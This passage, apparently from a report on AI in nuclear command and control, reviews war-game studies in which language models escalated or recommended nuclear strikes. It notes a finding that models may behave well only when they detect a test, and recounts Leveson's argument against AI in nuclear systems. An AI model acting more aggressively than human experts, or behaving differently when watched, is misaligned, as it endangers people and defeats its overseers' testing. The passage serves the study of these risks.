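The rates of nuclear use in these studies depend heavily on their design. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. In Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons 64% of the time, but in the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues no model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers. A game gives a model many chances to act, so some difference is natural. With a 2% chance on each of 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, the chance of at least one nuclear use would be

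$$1-0.98^{16}\approx 28\%$$

This is less than half of GPT-5.2's rate. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the growing hostility between the players.

The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis between two fictional countries and let them choose only the tenth move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

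Earlier models also escalated. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five in simulated conflicts, and all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, though nuclear strikes were rare, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. It is hard to say whether people would have done better because few studies give humans and models the same crisis, as *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out. In one exception, a war game between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, according to Payne.

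These experiments cannot show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. The models faced invented crises without the other information an officer would have, and newer models have since replaced many of them. But a simulation can reveal faults, such as contradictory answers or a sudden change near a deadline, and a serious fault is a good reason not to use a model as an adviser. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence in a model's favour, because Chupilkin's experiment suggests that it may depend on the model detecting that it is in a test.

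### Leveson's case for leaving AI out

Leveson would not use AI in nuclear command at all. She argues that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. A Mars probe crashed this way when its software registered normal vibrations in the landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Engineers therefore cannot establish safety by testing parts separately. For nuclear systems, Leveson wants simple designs, as little software as possible, and no technology that engineers cannot show to be safe, which rules out AI. She also thinks AI is hardly ever needed.

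Leveson credits the safety record so far mostly to conservative engineering and to keeping software out of critical functions. This explanation is convincing for the mechanical devices that prevent a bomb from exploding by accident. It fits the warning system less well, because NORAD depended heavily on software and its officers caught the false alarms of 1980 by checking the sensors. A ban on AI inside nuclear command would not remove the outside influences that worry Shanahan.

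Her doubts about assurance have held up better. Seven years later, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5. It called designing tests that predict how a model will behave in actual use an "open research problem".

Leveson's rule is most persuasive for programs that can hide evidence from officers or set weapons in motion. An exception is easier to justify for a program that only flags disagreements between a display and the sensors and leaves all the original data visible. It could still give false reassurance, but officers could check its output and carry on without it if it failed.
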